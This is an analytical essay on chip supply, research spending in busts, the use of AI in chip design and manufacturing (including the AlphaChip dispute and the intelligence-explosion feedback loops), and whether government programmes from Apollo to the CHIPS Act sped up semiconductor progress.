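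The money committed to date is far too little for that target. The initial investment is $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. That is about a quarter of TSMC's capital spending for 2026, and would pay for one or two fabs for 2 nm chips at Taiwanese prices. Even if it stays on schedule, Terafab would open around the time that TSMC and the memory makers start production at their own new fabs. If demand has weakened by then, Terafab's output will make the resulting glut worse.

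Terafab also has to buy machines from the same suppliers as everyone else. ASML's capacity for EUV machines should rise from 44 in 2025 to more than 80 in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Musk warned of a chip glut from China in 2028*, but established chipmakers are buying most of the available equipment. A machine that goes to Terafab instead of TSMC doesn't increase world supply, and an inexperienced company may make fewer working chips with it. Terafab would do more for supply if its orders led ASML to build more machines, or if fear of a new rival led TSMC to build more fabs.

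Lenders have little influence over the memory makers, which have more cash than they want to keep. SK Hynix is paying out about $75 billion to shareholders for 2026. Chip buyers depend more on lenders. Even the large cloud companies now borrow to build data centres, and smaller ones such as CoreWeave rely heavily on debt. If lenders became less willing to finance data centres, orders for chips could fall within months, while fabs already under construction would still open. Chipmakers would then cut their spending, which would hold back supply for years after credit became available again.

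Take-or-pay contracts would soften such a bust but not prevent it. Micron's customers have put up security worth only about a fifth of what they have promised to buy, and a bankrupt customer can't pay the rest.

### An accidental shortage

Supply and demand for chips usually change together, so it is hard to tell how much a loss of supply matters on its own. The 2011 floods in Thailand are useful evidence because they disrupted the supply of hard-disk drives for reasons unrelated to demand. That October, water swamped factories that made a large share of the world's drives and their parts. Hard disks aren't chips, but only a handful of companies made them, as with memory chips.

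World shipments of hard disks fell by almost 30% from one quarter to the next. Manufacturers' average price rose by a similar percentage, and the retail price of some models doubled. Western Digital, the worst-hit company, restarted some production within two months, and the industry's output was close to normal by the middle of 2012. Prices took much longer to come down, partly because of the flood and partly because Seagate and Western Digital were completing their purchases of two competitors, which they had agreed before the flood.

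Drive makers kept releasing better models. Hitachi introduced a four-terabyte desktop drive in December 2011, when the shortage was near its worst. The engineers and their designs had survived, so the industry lost months of production but little technical progress. A similar disaster at TSMC would reduce supply for longer, because its factories are harder to replace.

### Research during a bust

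Companies protect research in a downturn much more than they protect construction. The figures in the table come from the annual accounts of Intel and Micron, before inflation:

| | Sales | Capital spending | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2000 to 2002 | −21% | −30% | +4% |
| Intel, 2007 to 2009 | −8% | −10% | −2% |
| Micron, 2022 to 2023 | −49% | −36% | no change |

World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom, yet Intel spent more on research in 2002 than it had in 2000. A company can postpone building a fab, but if it dismisses the team working on its next manufacturing process, it may have nothing competitive to sell when demand returns. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Intel announced it would spend $7 billion on American fabs for its next node, 32 nm.

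New nodes also kept arriving. Intel introduced 45 nm chips in November 2007 and 32 nm chips in January 2010, just over two years apart. The gap after the 2001 bust was longer. Intel's first 130 nm processors came out in mid-2001 and its first 90 nm processors in early 2004. Money probably wasn't the main reason, since leaking transistors became a serious problem for all chipmakers around then.

TSMC had hoped to start making 28 nm chips in 2010 but did not start until late 2011. Technical difficulties again explain the delay better than lack of money does, because TSMC raised its capital spending by about 40% in 2009, when most of the industry was cutting, and more than doubled it in 2010.

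Intel and TSMC were among the strongest companies in the industry, so judging by them may understate the harm busts do. But according to the lag formula, even a 10% cut in chip research worldwide for one year would have left progress only about five weeks behind at the end of that year, and less than three weeks behind after ten years.

Busts can have a lasting effect by destroying companies. The German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, and Japan's Elpida followed in 2012, before Micron bought it. Rivals later adopted a transistor layout that Qimonda had announced a year before its collapse, but only three large DRAM makers remained, which is one reason buyers had so few alternatives in 2026.

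Shortages may speed up the adoption of new technology. A manufacturer with no room for more machines can still get more memory from each wafer by moving to a denser process. SK Hynix plans to move quickly to its newest DRAM process while its new fabs are under construction. It had already developed that process, so the shortage leads to earlier mass production but does little to improve the best chip available.

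## Could AI itself set the pace of chip progress?

Chipmakers keep funding research even in a downturn, but a limited number of people can do it. AI could remove that limit, and if AI systems did most of the world's chip research, whoever ran them might set the pace of progress. AI already does some of this research, mostly in design.

### Where AI enters the work

Engineers designing a chip first choose its architecture, meaning which units it will have and how data will move between them. They then write code that describes the circuits, check that the circuits work, and arrange them on the silicon. Finally, they send the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Much of this work suits AI because it is done in code and other software can check it. An AI agent can change a circuit, run a simulation, read the errors and try again hundreds of times.

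AI is also used in chip manufacturing. Light blurs on its way to the wafer, so engineers distort the pattern on the lithography mask to compensate, and calculating the distortions takes a lot of computing. The chipmaker Substrate made its lithography calculations several times faster with AlphaEvolve, Google's AI coding agent, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Schrödinger used the same agent to make its models for simulating molecules and materials about four times faster. Such models could help chipmakers search for new materials. In fabs, machine-learning programs look for defects in images of wafers and help keep machines correctly adjusted.

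### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip has one of the longest records of any AI design tool, and the most disputed. It places a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, one at a time. After each complete layout it gets a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, and over many attempts it learns to score better. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human experts' layouts. Google later used it in three generations of its TPU chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

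Other researchers could not reproduce the results, partly because Google had not released all its data and code. *Nature* publicly flagged concerns about the paper and withdrew an accompanying commentary, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that critics had not run the method properly, because they had skipped the training on earlier chips, used one-twentieth as many programs to gather experience, and tested outdated designs. According to *That Chip Has Sailed*, *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the work.

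In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated the comparison to answer these objections. They used the trained model Google had released, about ten times as many experience-gathering programs as before, and more modern test cases. The main alternative to AlphaChip was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and applies gradually stricter rules for keeping them.

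The main comparison covered nine cases, with three designs each tested in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven cases, while AlphaChip did better on signal timing in six. For one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900, and a commercial program from Cadence fewer than three. The Cadence program also produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

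These results make it hard to believe that AlphaChip is far better than other methods in general. It may still be useful to Google, which has trained it on its own chips and can use versions that outsiders can't test. But the critic Madden points out in Communications of the ACM that Google could settle much of the argument by running the public tests itself. Even if AlphaChip clearly won, that would show an advantage in only one step of chip design.

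### From single circuits to whole chips

AlphaEvolve can improve circuits as well as calculations. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The change passed verification and went into the design of an upcoming TPU, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which gives no figure for the gain. By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in TPU design.

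OpenAI has published more numbers for Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that it developed with Broadcom. AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic circuits were 56%, 21% and 10% better than human designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. The gains for whole units were smaller. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix units by 10% and its vector units by 8%. If those units took up a third of the chip, AI would have reduced its total area by about 3%.

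OpenAI's chip team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months with AI's help, according to the company's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). An advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. But Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team, and the companies also credit Broadcom's experience. Nobody built the same chip without AI, so it is hard to say how much time AI saved.

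In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Most of that lead probably comes from an architecture chosen by people and from newer memory. Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison because it has the same type of memory as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño and Rubin cost about the same for a given amount of output.

Some AI agents now design complete processors, though not very good ones. According to Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, the startup Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification and 12 hours later had a layout for a processor about as fast as an entry-level Intel chip from 2011. Verkor had only simulated this processor. A later Verkor paper, listed in *CHIA* (2026), describes an agent that built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. Another startup, Architect Labs, says its AI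 turned two engineers' specification into an AI chip design in under two weeks, though the company had run the design only on a reprogrammable chip.

Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, have been harder to automate. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents designed such circuits from start to finish while people set the specification, checked progress and occasionally commented. The agents wrote most of the tools they needed as they worked. But the circuits used an old 130 nm manufacturing process, which is far easier to design for than the most advanced processes.

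The big design software companies are selling agents too. Synopsys plans to make a platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). The Chinese company Empyrean says its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one. All such speed-up figures come from the vendors or their customers and are often measured against different baselines, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

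### Three feedback loops

Better AI could design better chips, which could then train better AI. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build this loop. By October 2026, investors valued the company at $4 billion, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Goldie hopes to cut the time needed to design a chip to a week, which would make it worth designing specialized chips for many small markets.

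*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves AI methods, which requires no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to improve the quality of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

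| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt the technology and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out obstacles such as regulation. Current types of chips could provide only about a hundredfold of the estimated millionfold improvement in chip technology.

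They expect software to move first because AI companies can observe their own work and test new ideas quickly. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1% without new chips. Chip research is harder to automate. Experienced engineers pass on much of the knowledge to new ones inside chip companies, so AI companies have little data on it. Many ideas also need physical experiments. They expect production to come last because it also needs capable robots.

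A loop accelerates if doubling the research more than doubles the result. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of hardware research inputs has brought about five doublings of computing per dollar. This agrees with the research model, where an exponent b of about 0.2 gives 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 doublings. But those inputs included laboratories, machines and test wafers as well as people's thinking, so Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller return when only the thinking increases, though probably still more than one doubling.

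### Ten times the research

Suppose AI suddenly raised the world's effective research effort on chips tenfold, which is like adding 4.5 million researchers to the roughly 500,000 there are now. In the lag formula f becomes 10, and after five years

L = −ln(10 − 9·e^(−0.067 × 5)) / 0.067 ≈ −19 years

The negative lag means chips would be about 19 years ahead of ordinary progress. If the extra research began now, the chips of late 2031 would match those otherwise expected around 2050. Their energy efficiency would exceed even the high end of the estimated limit for CMOS, so chipmakers would have to replace CMOS within five years.

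The formula also assumes that ten times the thinking produces ten times the research. But a wafer takes around three months to go through a leading-edge fab, however fast the researchers think. Suppose a new process takes five years to develop, in ten rounds of three months' thinking and three months in the fab. If AI did the thinking ten times as fast, the project would still take almost three years. Research would run only 1.8 times as fast, and after five years chips would be three years ahead instead of 19. Even instant thinking would put them less than four years ahead.

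Millions of AI researchers would also duplicate some of each other's work, especially if they were copies of the same model. The table shows the effect of each obstacle separately.

| Obstacle to the tenfold effort | Years ahead after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Some duplicated work (k = ¾) | 14 |
| More duplicated work (k = ½) | 9 |
| Half of research time spent waiting for wafers | 3 |

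These leads are in the laboratory. If new machines and fabs take another two to three years, buyers in the last case would be only one and a half to two years ahead after five years.

AI could shorten the wait by replacing experiments. If better simulations halved the number of rounds in the example, research would run 3.6 times as fast and the laboratory lead would be about eight years. The effect therefore depends less on the number of AI researchers than on how well they can predict what will happen on a wafer.

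### Design gains come first

A company can use a better circuit in its next chip, and an existing fab can make that chip. Davidson and colleagues estimate that production of a new design can begin within weeks, whereas an improved lithography machine has to be built and installed first. Making as many AI chips as already exist would still take about a year.

Faster design shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. OpenAI taped out its Jalapeño chip in November 2025 and plans to start using it by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production at the end of 2027. If volume production comes two years after tape-out, cutting design time from 18 or 24 months to nine shortens the whole process by only a fifth to a third.

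Design improvements can also run out, because designers can remove the overhead in an AI chip's arithmetic only once. After that, progress would depend mainly on better transistors, memory and packaging, which take experiments and new machines to develop. AI is unlikely to speed up manufacturing much before 2030, because companies have already planned most of the nodes and fabs that will be in use by then.

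### Why AI might only keep the trend going

Engineers have used software to place and connect transistors for decades, because nobody could arrange billions of them by hand. The historical growth rate already includes the benefits of those tools. AI may be the next in a long series of improvements that the industry needs only to maintain its pace, just as it needed 18 times as much research. Cadence and Synopsys had reported hundreds of designs made with their AI tools by 2024, yet transistor density is growing more slowly than it used to.

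A slow loop also limits how explosive progress can become. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. That is very hard for hardware because building fabs and processing wafers takes time, although progress could still accelerate.

The best reply to the sceptics is that older tools each did one task and left engineers to decide what to do next, while agents can now carry out a whole sequence of tasks. This is a good reason to expect faster design, but a weaker one to expect faster manufacturing, where the evidence so far is mostly of faster calculations.

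### Who would gain control

If AI becomes a large part of chip research, the companies with the most capable models will gain influence over the pace of progress. OpenAI programmed Jalapeño with the help of an internal version of its coding agent, Codex. Google has sold AlphaEvolve to cloud customers since July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), but an AI company could keep its best tools for its own chips.

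Chipmakers would still have considerable bargaining power. Nvidia trains specialised models on its own designs and documents, which outsiders can't see, and an AI company can't run experiments on a leading-edge process without a chipmaker's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the chip technology loop to spread power more widely than the software loop would, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gaining some as well as the United States. The production loop could favour countries that build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

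AI could also make it less effective to slow progress by reducing human research. If AI only makes each engineer more productive, halving the number of engineers still halves the research effort, and chips fall about 4.2 years behind after a decade. But if AI can work without engineers and does 90% of the research, halving the human part reduces the total by only 5%, and the delay is about four months. Companies could shorten that delay by running more AI researchers. Restrictions on test wafers or new machines would be harder to get around, because AI researchers need them as much as human researchers do.

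## Have governments managed to speed up chip progress?

So far, governments have tried harder than anyone else outside the chip industry to speed up chip progress. They have bought chips that nobody else wanted, made companies share patents, paid for joint research and subsidised factories. The oldest efforts probably sped up progress the most, even though governments have spent the most on the newest ones.

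### The first customers

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. The first ones were slow, replaced only a few components and cost many times as much as separate transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. But they were small and used little power, which mattered in missiles and spacecraft. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

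The economist John Tilton estimated how much of the industry's output the American government bought, and at what average price the industry sold its circuits:

| Year | Government share of sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 37% | $2.33 |

Apollo, which gets much of the credit for this, did matter at the very start, but missiles and other military equipment must have accounted for most of the government's purchases. NASA puts Apollo's share at about 60% of the world's integrated circuits by 1963, without giving a source. The guidance computer project needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. Dividing sales by average prices suggests that the industry had made about 600,000 circuits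 by the end of 1963 and 12 million by the end of 1965. Apollo's 200,000 would be a third of the 1963 total but less than 2% of the 1965 total.

Jack Kilby developed the integrated circuit at Texas Instruments with little military funding, according to Mowery (2011) in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. Mowery compares the prospect of a large military order to a prize, because it led the company to spend its own money on something the armed forces would buy. Orders also reached new companies more easily than research contracts did. In 1959, new companies received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales.

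Tilton's figures give a rough estimate of how much sooner prices fell because of these orders. From 1962 to 1968, cumulative output doubled between 11 and 12 times, and the price fell by about 23% with each doubling. Without the government's purchases, and with all other purchases unchanged, the industry would have made about 3 million circuits by the end of 1965, a total it actually reached around the end of 1964. If prices depend only on cumulative output, they would have lagged their actual path by about a year in 1965 and eight months in 1968.

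The real gain could have been several years, because commercial customers bought integrated circuits only after the price had fallen. In 1962, when the circuits cost $50 each, they bought none. But costs may also fall over time regardless of volume, and computer makers would eventually have wanted smaller circuits anyway. A gain of one to three years seems reasonable. The whole industry benefited, because the military was buying the cheapest and most advanced circuits.

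The Pentagon tried to lead the industry again in the 1980s with a programme called VHSIC, which spent about $1 billion on very fast chips for weapons. By then commercial customers bought most of the world's chips. Intel refused to take part, partly because security rules might have stopped it from selling the results. It used its own money to develop a processor with more than a million transistors. In 1988, only one military system, the F-111D jet, was receiving new circuit boards with VHSIC chips.

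The US government bought 72% of integrated circuits in 1965. A government would need far more money to do the same today. Buying 72% of the AI chips that Epoch AI covers would have cost about $140 billion in 2025, and it would have achieved little because buyers already wanted more AI chips than manufacturers could supply.

### Opening Bell's patents

Governments can also speed up progress by giving more companies access to an invention. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor at its Bell Labs in 1947. Two years later the Justice Department sued to break the company up. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept its monopoly but had to stay out of other industries and license all its existing patents free of charge. It held 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents in force.

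Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations are a rough count of follow-on inventions. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners. Each match was from the same year and field as the Bell patent and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit began in 1949.

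Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups of patents equally often. They cited Bell's more often from 1955, after Bell had offered to license them, until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over five years the decree raised follow-on invention by 17%, or roughly 1,000 citations. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by only about 6%.

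In telephone equipment, however, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factory, so a newcomer could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. Free patents helped in industries where Bell wasn't selling, including the young chip industry.

An earlier decision mattered more for the transistor itself. In 1952, while still facing the lawsuit, Bell began licensing its transistor patents to any company that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and taught the buyers how to make transistors. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) used the same matching method on 72 transistor patents and found that citations to them rose by about 135%. Citations did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, which suggests that getting a licence mattered much more than its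 price.

The 135% figure is less certain than the 17% figure, because hardly any other invention of the 1940s was comparable to the transistor. Bell might also have licensed the patents without government pressure. Many observers thought it was trying to please the government, but its engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Nagler and colleagues can't tell whether licensing produced more inventions or only earlier ones, but this hardly matters for the pace of progress, because getting the same inventions earlier also speeds it up.

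Gordon Moore later called the antitrust suit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry". The suit cost the government little more than lawyers' fees. A similar order against TSMC or ASML would probably achieve less, because much of those companies' knowledge is held by their engineers and suppliers rather than recorded in patents.

### Japan's joint laboratory

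In the mid-1970s, a senior manager from Japan's telephone company visited IBM and came home believing he had seen a one-megabit memory chip. The best chips on the market held 16 kilobits. The news alarmed Japan's industry ministry. In response, it brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a four-year research programme in 1976 on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting many thousands of transistors on a chip.

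The programme cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to METI, the ministry's successor. Researchers from the five rivals worked in one laboratory on manufacturing techniques they would all need, while the companies kept competing on products. METI reports that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and that products using the programme's results earned more than 2.2 trillion yen in five years. The Computer History Museum's *1978* credits a follow-on phase with putting Japan ahead in 64-kilobit memory chips.

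Nobody has separated the project's effect from everything else that helped Japanese chipmakers, such as cheap loans, heavy investment and fewer defective chips. By the ministry's own estimate, subsidies never exceeded about half a percent of the five companies' sales. Comparing market shares before and after the project can't show that these small subsidies caused such a large change.

The project also probably didn't make memory chips improve faster, since new generations of DRAM arrived about every three years both before and after it. It mainly changed which country led. Its clearest benefit to the rest of the world was in lithography, where it helped Nikon and Canon develop machines that soon competed with American ones.

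### What Sematech did

American chipmakers responded by copying the idea. In 1987, 14 of them formed Sematech, a joint research company for manufacturing technology. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, half of the budget.

Sematech could have either raised or lowered its members' total research spending. It might have raised spending by committing companies to research that helps everyone, including rivals, and that none would pay for alone. Or it might have lowered spending by saving them from all doing the same work. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested this by comparing members' research spending with that of other American chip companies, before and after 1988. They adjusted for each company's usual spending, its age and the state of the industry that year.

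Sematech's members cut their research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year, which was 9% of all research spending in the sample. Irwin and Klenow conclude that Sematech mostly removed duplicated work. They add that this does not justify a subsidy, since companies gain from sharing research and should be willing to pay for it themselves.

The estimate is shaky, however. It covers only 6 of the 14 members. For *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. They also found that two sets of figures were swapped in the published tables. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied widely with the choice of companies and method. Their best reading is that members' spending fell somewhat.

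Even if Sematech did lower its members' spending, the companies may only have stopped repeating each other's work, which would not slow progress. In the research model, Sematech lowers spending but raises progress per dollar, so the net effect on progress could be positive or negative. Intel contributed about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. But three other members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving its money to equipment makers.

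Government funding for Sematech ended in 1996, and the remaining members then paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the one certain sign that Sematech was worth having. It also supports the critics' case, because companies willing to pay for something may not need a subsidy. The subsidy may still have been necessary at first, when rivals who had never worked together had no evidence that doing so would be worth the money.

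Sematech's best claim to have sped up the frontier is its 1992 plan to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology. A few years later, the industry switched from a three-year cycle to a two-year one. Six years at the new pace gives three generations, which would have taken nine years at the old pace. Competition between Intel and AMD was another likely cause of the switch, and nobody knows what Sematech's share was. If it was a tenth, Sematech brought chips forward by nearly four months. By the lag formula, adding $100 million a year to the roughly $6 billion that chip companies then spent on research would have brought them forward by only six or seven weeks.

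### Who paid for EUV?

Extreme ultraviolet lithography is the hardest case to judge, because it took more than thirty years to develop and public money came mostly at the beginning. In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, printed patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Researchers at Bell Labs and at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, were soon doing similar work. Glass absorbs this light, so machines must focus it with mirrors made of dozens of very thin layers. Researchers at the American laboratories already knew how to make such mirrors from their work on X-rays and nuclear fusion.

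The US government stopped funding the work in 1996. Intel feared the team would break up, so in 1997 it set up EUV LLC with AMD and Motorola. The partners, later joined by others, committed about $250 million to pay researchers at Livermore and two other national laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. ASML joined in 1999, but Nikon and Canon, then the leading makers of lithography machines, did not. By 2001 the laboratories had a prototype that could print whole chip patterns.

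Turning the prototype into a product took ASML another 18 years, mainly because the light source was too weak. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML 1.4 billion euros for research on EUV and larger wafers. They also agreed to buy 23% of its shares, but ASML passed the roughly 3.9 billion euros they paid on to its other shareholders. ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source. TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2019.

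ASML says it spent more than 6 billion euros on EUV research over 17 years. Private companies paid for most of the development, since public funding was small in comparison, even including European grants to ASML and its suppliers. But government laboratories had already shown that the mirrors worked, and the companies hired scientists whom governments had trained and equipped for other purposes.

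Somebody would probably still have developed EUV without public money. NTT and Bell Labs had started on their own, and the chipmakers that paid for the prototype badly wanted a successor to ordinary lithography. They might have chosen a different one, though, because companies in the 1990s were also working on printing with electrons, ions and X-rays. The US government spent heavily on a form of X-ray lithography that IBM favoured, but the technology never reached volume production.

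The light source delayed EUV by a decade. It might still have been the last part ready if early research had gone more slowly, in which case EUV would have arrived little later than it did. But if ASML and Cymer could only begin serious work once a prototype existed, most of an early delay would have pushed back EUV's entry into production in 2019. The public laboratories may therefore have brought EUV forward by zero to about five years.

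A delay to EUV would have delayed chips by less, since TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines. But 5 nm chips, including Nvidia's H100, would have needed even more exposures per layer with DUV, so a long delay to EUV would have delayed them or made them more expensive. If public research brought such chips forward by even one year, it was very good value. By the lag formula, gaining a year over a decade through general research would take 14% more research worldwide, or about $18 billion a year at today's level of spending.

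### The CHIPS Act

Since 2022, governments have spent most of their chip funding on factories. The American CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research, plus a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a chip factory, which Congress later raised to 35%. Chipmakers worldwide spent roughly $180 billion on factories and equipment in 2022. Spread over five years, the $39 billion would equal about 4% of that amount each year.

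Intel won the largest award, up to $7.9 billion. TSMC won $6.6 billion, Micron $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion. TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, more than two years before the Act. The fab began producing 4 nm chips at the end of 2024, about two years after TSMC's fabs in Taiwan did. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment from $65 billion to $165 billion without a new grant. At the time, it faced the threat of American tariffs, and its American customers wanted more local production.

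So far, the Act has had a clearer effect on where TSMC builds than on how much it builds. The company's total capital spending fell for two years after the Act passed. TSMC still started production of its newest process, 2 nm, in Taiwan.

The research money had a better chance of speeding up progress. The industry spends about $130 billion a year on research. Adding $11 billion over five years would put chips nearly four weeks ahead by the end of that period, provided companies didn't cut their own research. A well-chosen project could do much more, as EUV shows. Most of the research money was meant for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share equipment that few could afford alone. A non-profit called Natcast was to run it.

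In January 2025, the Biden administration signed an agreement to give Natcast up to $6.3 billion. Seven months later, the Trump administration's Commerce Department declared the agreement unlawful and set out to recover a total of $7.4 billion. Natcast dismissed most of its staff. The department said it would use the research money differently, and in December 2025 it announced up to $150 million for xLight, a start-up that wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator. The government would receive shares in return.

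The government also became one of Intel's largest shareholders. In August 2025 it agreed to take just under 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The $8.9 billion was about half of what Intel planned to spend on factories and equipment that year. The deal eased the conditions on the grants but didn't increase the total Intel was due from the government.

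Its main effect may have been on confidence in Intel. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company the following month, though it might have done so anyway. Keeping Intel alive could matter for progress in leading-edge chips, because Intel is the first company to adopt High-NA lithography and one of only two alternatives to TSMC. The benefit is hard to measure and depends on whether Intel's 14A process works.

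### Japan and Europe try again

Japan is trying to build its own leading-edge chipmaker, which is more ambitious than attracting a foreign fab. Rapidus, founded in 2022, intends to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM, although no Japanese company has made logic chips anywhere near the leading edge for many years. The government plans to give it a total of about 2.9 trillion yen (about $19 billion) by early 2028, which is less than half of what TSMC spent on factories and equipment in 2025 alone. The eight companies that founded Rapidus put in only 7.3 billion yen at first, and private investors added roughly 170 billion yen in early 2026.

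Rapidus made working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. If it succeeds, it will be about two years behind TSMC, so it won't improve the best available chip, but it could add some supply and give customers another supplier to choose from. The project could still fail, because making good chips in large numbers is much harder than making test transistors. Private investors' caution suggests they see the same risk.

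Europe has relied more on foreign companies. The European Chips Act of 2023 set a goal of raising Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. Germany offered Intel almost 10 billion euros for a leading-edge site in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. Germany is also paying 5 billion euros towards a TSMC fab in Dresden, about half its cost. That fab will make chips for cars and industry on nodes that were new in the 2010s.

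The European Court of Auditors estimated in 2025 that public and private funding under the European Chips Act would total about 86 billion euros by 2030, while the world's largest manufacturers had budgeted 405 billion for 2020 to 2023 alone. The Court cited a forecast that Europe's share would reach only 11.7%. The European Commission began preparing a second Chips Act the same year.

One smaller European project does aim at the frontier. The Belgian research centre imec is building a 2.5 billion euro pilot line for processes beyond 2 nm. Public sources are providing a little over half of the money, and companies including ASML are providing the rest. Chipmakers from anywhere in the world already test new machines and materials at imec, so its discoveries are more likely to speed up the whole industry than to help Europe in particular.

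### Whether public money adds anything

Critics of subsidies argue that companies take the money for things they would have done anyway, or would have done elsewhere. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion in Taiwan and $13 billion in the United States, and demand justifies building one. A $3 billion American subsidy moves the fab, but the company still pays $10 billion and the world gets the same number of chips. Only a subsidy larger than the difference in cost would give the company a reason to build more. Even then, a shortage of machines or engineers might stop it.

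A fab in Arizona may still be worth the money because it would protect the supply of chips if a war or an earthquake hit Taiwan, but that is a different aim from making chips improve faster.

Research grants can replace private money too. Wallsten (2000) found that small American technology companies cut their own research spending after winning government grants, while Klette and Moen (1997) found little sign of this among Norwegian companies. The result seems to depend on whether the company would have done the work without the grant. TSMC and Nvidia, for example, will pay for the next node and the next AI chip without government help because they expect to earn the money back within a few years.

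Companies have less reason to pay for a technology that might fail, would take twenty years and would help their rivals just as much. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography looked like that in the 1980s, and the integrated circuit was a smaller risk of the same kind until the Air Force and NASA promised to buy it. In both cases the government paid while the risk was highest, and companies took over once they could see a product. This pattern is suggestive, but it partly reflects people's tendency to remember the successes. X-ray lithography was just as risky and would have been just as widely useful, but the public money spent on it did little for chips.

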